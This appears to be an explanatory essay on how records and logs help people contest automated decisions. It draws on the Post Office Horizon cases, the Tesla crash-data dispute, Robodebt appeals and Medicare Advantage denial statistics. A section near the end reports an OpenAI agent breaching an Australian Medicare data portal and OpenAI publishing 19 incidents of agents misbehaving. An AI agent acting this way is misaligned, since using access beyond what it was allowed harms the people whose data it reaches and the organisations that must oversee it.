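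When 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office, it at first resisted disclosing the error log. After the claimants' expert had read the log, Mr Justice Fraser found in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019) that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that the original system was "not remotely robust". In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in Horizon as a real loss that the accused had to explain. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

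In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, whose expert evidence it had relied on, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters didn't see that advice until 2020.

The presumption matters for AI because logs will increasingly be used as evidence. If our lender's log lists two missed payments, a court that presumes the log is right leaves the applicant to prove she paid. Requiring lenders to prove in every case that their computers work would be wasteful, which is partly why Parliament dropped the old rule. A better rule would make an organisation hand over its list of known faults and recent software changes whenever someone gives a plausible reason to doubt a record. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption.

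### The crash data Tesla could not find

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while looking for his dropped phone. The car, which had Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance software, hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued.

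After a crash, the car's computer normally packs its data into a file and sends it to Tesla. The company can turn this file into a video of what the car's systems detected and did. The claimants asked for the data and the video from May 2023. Tesla searched its servers by two identification numbers, found no such file, and told the claimants and the court that it didn't have one.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the claimants obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole file and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The claimants accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour as a penalty. She found that Tesla had been negligent but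 had not deliberately concealed the data, and noted that the claimants had it three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs its failure had caused.

The claimants said the recovered logs would prove that the car's radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers that distance in just under four seconds. The driver couldn't have supplied that detail from memory, and it matters in a dispute over whether the software should have warned him or braked.

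In August 2025 the jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. It isn't clear how much the missing data influenced the award. Tesla argued in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that the data influenced the jury a great deal. According to the motion, three witnesses testified only about the missing data, and one of the claimants' experts told the press that the jury had imposed punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla had reason to stress this because it wanted a new trial. Judge Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the claimants argue that it suggested the company knew its product was defective.

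Two outside experts discussed the missing data in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), but they didn't suggest that it had inflamed the jury. They emphasised that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored drivers poorly and marketed the cars aggressively. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page.

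The claimants got the data because a recoverable copy remained in a computer that Tesla didn't hold. If the car had been scrapped, Tesla's mistaken answer would probably have stood. A lender can avoid this kind of failure with little effort by choosing a few old decisions at random each month and checking that its staff can find every record for each one.

### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

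In Robodebt, some people completed all of the first four steps. They noticed that the debt was wrong, appealed to a tribunal, got a hearing and won. The scheme carried on because the department responsible didn't apply the rulings to anyone else.

Kyrou (2024) reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the use of averaged income to prove a debt in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022, and accepted it in about 114 others. The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private and didn't publish its decisions.

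Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, decided one of the most important cases in March 2017. He asked the department to address specific legal questions and invited it to attend the hearing. The department sent written arguments instead of attending, and left two of his questions unanswered. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful and set the debt aside.

The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions, but it chose not to. It also didn't mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. An internal recommendation in May 2018 against challenging one decision included the warning that doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". By accepting each defeat, the department lost only the debt in that case and kept using averaging.

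The robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). There was one adverse ruling for roughly every 880 of those people. The manager of the department's appeals branch admitted to the official inquiry that she hadn't read the key ruling, and said a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Even if that is true, a count of lost cases by reason would have shown that the tribunal kept rejecting the same method.

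Other safeguards failed because officials withheld what they knew. In-house lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and concluded in April that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. The commission didn't refer either official to prosecutors, because their key admissions can't be used in a criminal trial.

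In 2018 Carney, who was no longer on the tribunal, published an article attacking the scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the article and another tribunal ruling led the government to seek outside legal advice. The draft advice, which arrived that August, was that averaging was not permissible. Officials never had it finalised and didn't act on it.

Two Federal Court cases led the government to correct the error, which the tribunal had been unable to make it do. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt, and the department recalculated it to zero before the court could rule. Deanna Amato also sued, and while her case was under way, the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt was invalid, and it soon stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It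 later cancelled existing debts of that kind and refunded what people had paid.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. It can compel an agency to attend a hearing and send an important question to a senior panel, whose decisions other members usually have to consider. Kyrou, a judge who then headed the old tribunal, would like to think that these powers would have led it to tackle Robodebt by March 2017.

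He may be right, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle. This is a serious loophole, because an agency can cancel the debt of everyone who complains and keep collecting from the rest. The duty to report systemic problems helps only if somebody counts settlements as well as rulings.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and having a public body audit them. Such an audit doesn't depend on anyone appealing. The commission also wanted the Ombudsman to keep a log of communications with any agency under investigation, which would make it easier to prove later who had said what.

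A good log helps most with finding other cases of a known error, which is the stage where Robodebt failed. If our lender discovers that its software dropped a digit from one applicant's income, it can search the log for every other application with the same fault. Without a log, it would have to wait for the other applicants to complain.

### How often do people appeal?

Few organisations publish how often people contest their decisions, but American health insurers are an exception. In 2024, about 33 million people in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, were in private plans known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often require a doctor to get approval before a costly treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) is the latest report from KFF, a health research group, to count appeals.

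In 2024 the insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the decisions appealed (about 380,000). Nobody appealed the remaining denials, which numbered more than 3.6 million. The share appealed has risen from 7.5 percent in 2019.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of the denials appealed. That figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that reversals became less common. Insurers also no longer had to give the number of appeals in these public reports, so one that reports reversing 0 percent might have rejected every appeal or received none.

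Neither set of figures separates denials that involved AI from the rest, so they can't show whether the AI that insurers use to review requests makes more mistakes than their staff do. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

The 2025 data suggest that stronger outside review changes how organisations treat complaints. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review. Medicaid insurers reversed only 47 percent of appealed denials, and marketplace insurers only 43 percent. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may lead insurers to look harder at their own denials.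 The three types of plan also differ in their patients and treatments, so outside review is only one possible reason for the gap.

### Why reversals don't reveal the error rate

Appealed denials aren't a random sample, because a doctor is more likely to fight a denial that looks clearly mistaken. The 2024 figures therefore don't show that about 80 percent of all denials were wrong. Two invented insurers show how misleading the reversal rate can be. Each denies 1,000 requests, and we assume that appeals always reach the right answer.

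| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong denials appealed, and reversed | 92 | 92 |
| Right denials appealed, and upheld | 23 | 23 |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all denials that were wrong | 20% | 80% |

Both insurers would report the same figures, although insurer B makes four times as many mistakes. At insurer A, people are good at recognising wrong denials and appeal nearly half of them. At insurer B, people appeal correct and wrong denials equally often.

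The real figures for 2024 set only very wide limits on the share of denials that were wrong. That year, 11.5 percent of denials were appealed, and 80.7 percent of those were reversed. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was correct, at least 9 percent of all denials were wrong. The share would be 98 percent if every denial that wasn't appealed was also wrong. Even the lower limit is uncertain, because KFF points out that some of the original requests may have lacked the right paperwork. An insurer that approves a treatment after receiving a missing test result has not necessarily corrected its own error.

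Comparing insurers by their reversal rates can also mislead. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5 percent of appealed denials and Kaiser reversed 51 percent, but people appealed only 1.6 percent of Kaiser's denials. Centene's higher rate may mean that it makes more mistakes, asks for more paperwork or is more willing to reverse its decisions.

An insurer can measure its error rate by drawing denials at random, including those nobody appealed, and having independent doctors review them. A sample of 400 would give the rate to within about five percentage points. This requires a good record of each decision, because the reviewers need to see what the insurer knew at the time.

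### Who finds out when an AI agent misbehaves?

Appeals work only if people know that something has happened to them. An AI agent can cause harm that its victim never sees, so the company that runs the agent often has to take the first step.

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Publishing them lets other companies look for the same faults in their own systems. But the public can't tell from 19 cases how often agents misbehave without also knowing how many tasks they carried out and how thoroughly OpenAI looked.

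In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Even if the direct effects were minor, a three-month delay makes it harder for the victim to check what the agent did. An organisation that keeps its logs for only six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, would have had about three months left to investigate. Until it found out what had happened, it would have had to rely on the developer's account of the damage.

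The AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents to regulators. Under Article 73, developers of high-risk systems must generally do so within 15 days of learning about them. Under Article 55, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Neither article makes a developer tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, although that organisation is best placed to check its own records and warn the people in them. A sensible rule would require the developer to notify that organisation within days, even if the investigation isn't finished.

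### The missing comparison

These cases can't show how well records usually work, because inquiries are held after disasters, not when a clerk finds a mistyped income in a log and corrects it. There may be many such corrections, although few participants in Chappidi and colleagues' survey said that outsiders had challenged their organisation's records.

The evidence includes no study comparing how many errors organisations correct with and without a duty to keep records. New laws will make such a study easier. Colorado's three-year record-keeping rule begins in January 2027, so researchers could compare lenders there with those in neighbouring states. In the EU, they could compare older high-risk systems that are exempt from the new logging duties with newer ones that are covered. Neither comparison would be perfect. For example, the newer EU systems may also be more accurate.

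An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could take 200 past loan decisions, introduce known faults into half of them, and give each case to two investigators, one with the full log and one with only the application and the refusal letter. They could count how many faults each group found, how many sound decisions it wrongly called faulty, and how many other affected applicants it identified. To learn whether a legal duty makes a difference, they would also need to follow real complaints until the lender had corrected the decision or refused to.
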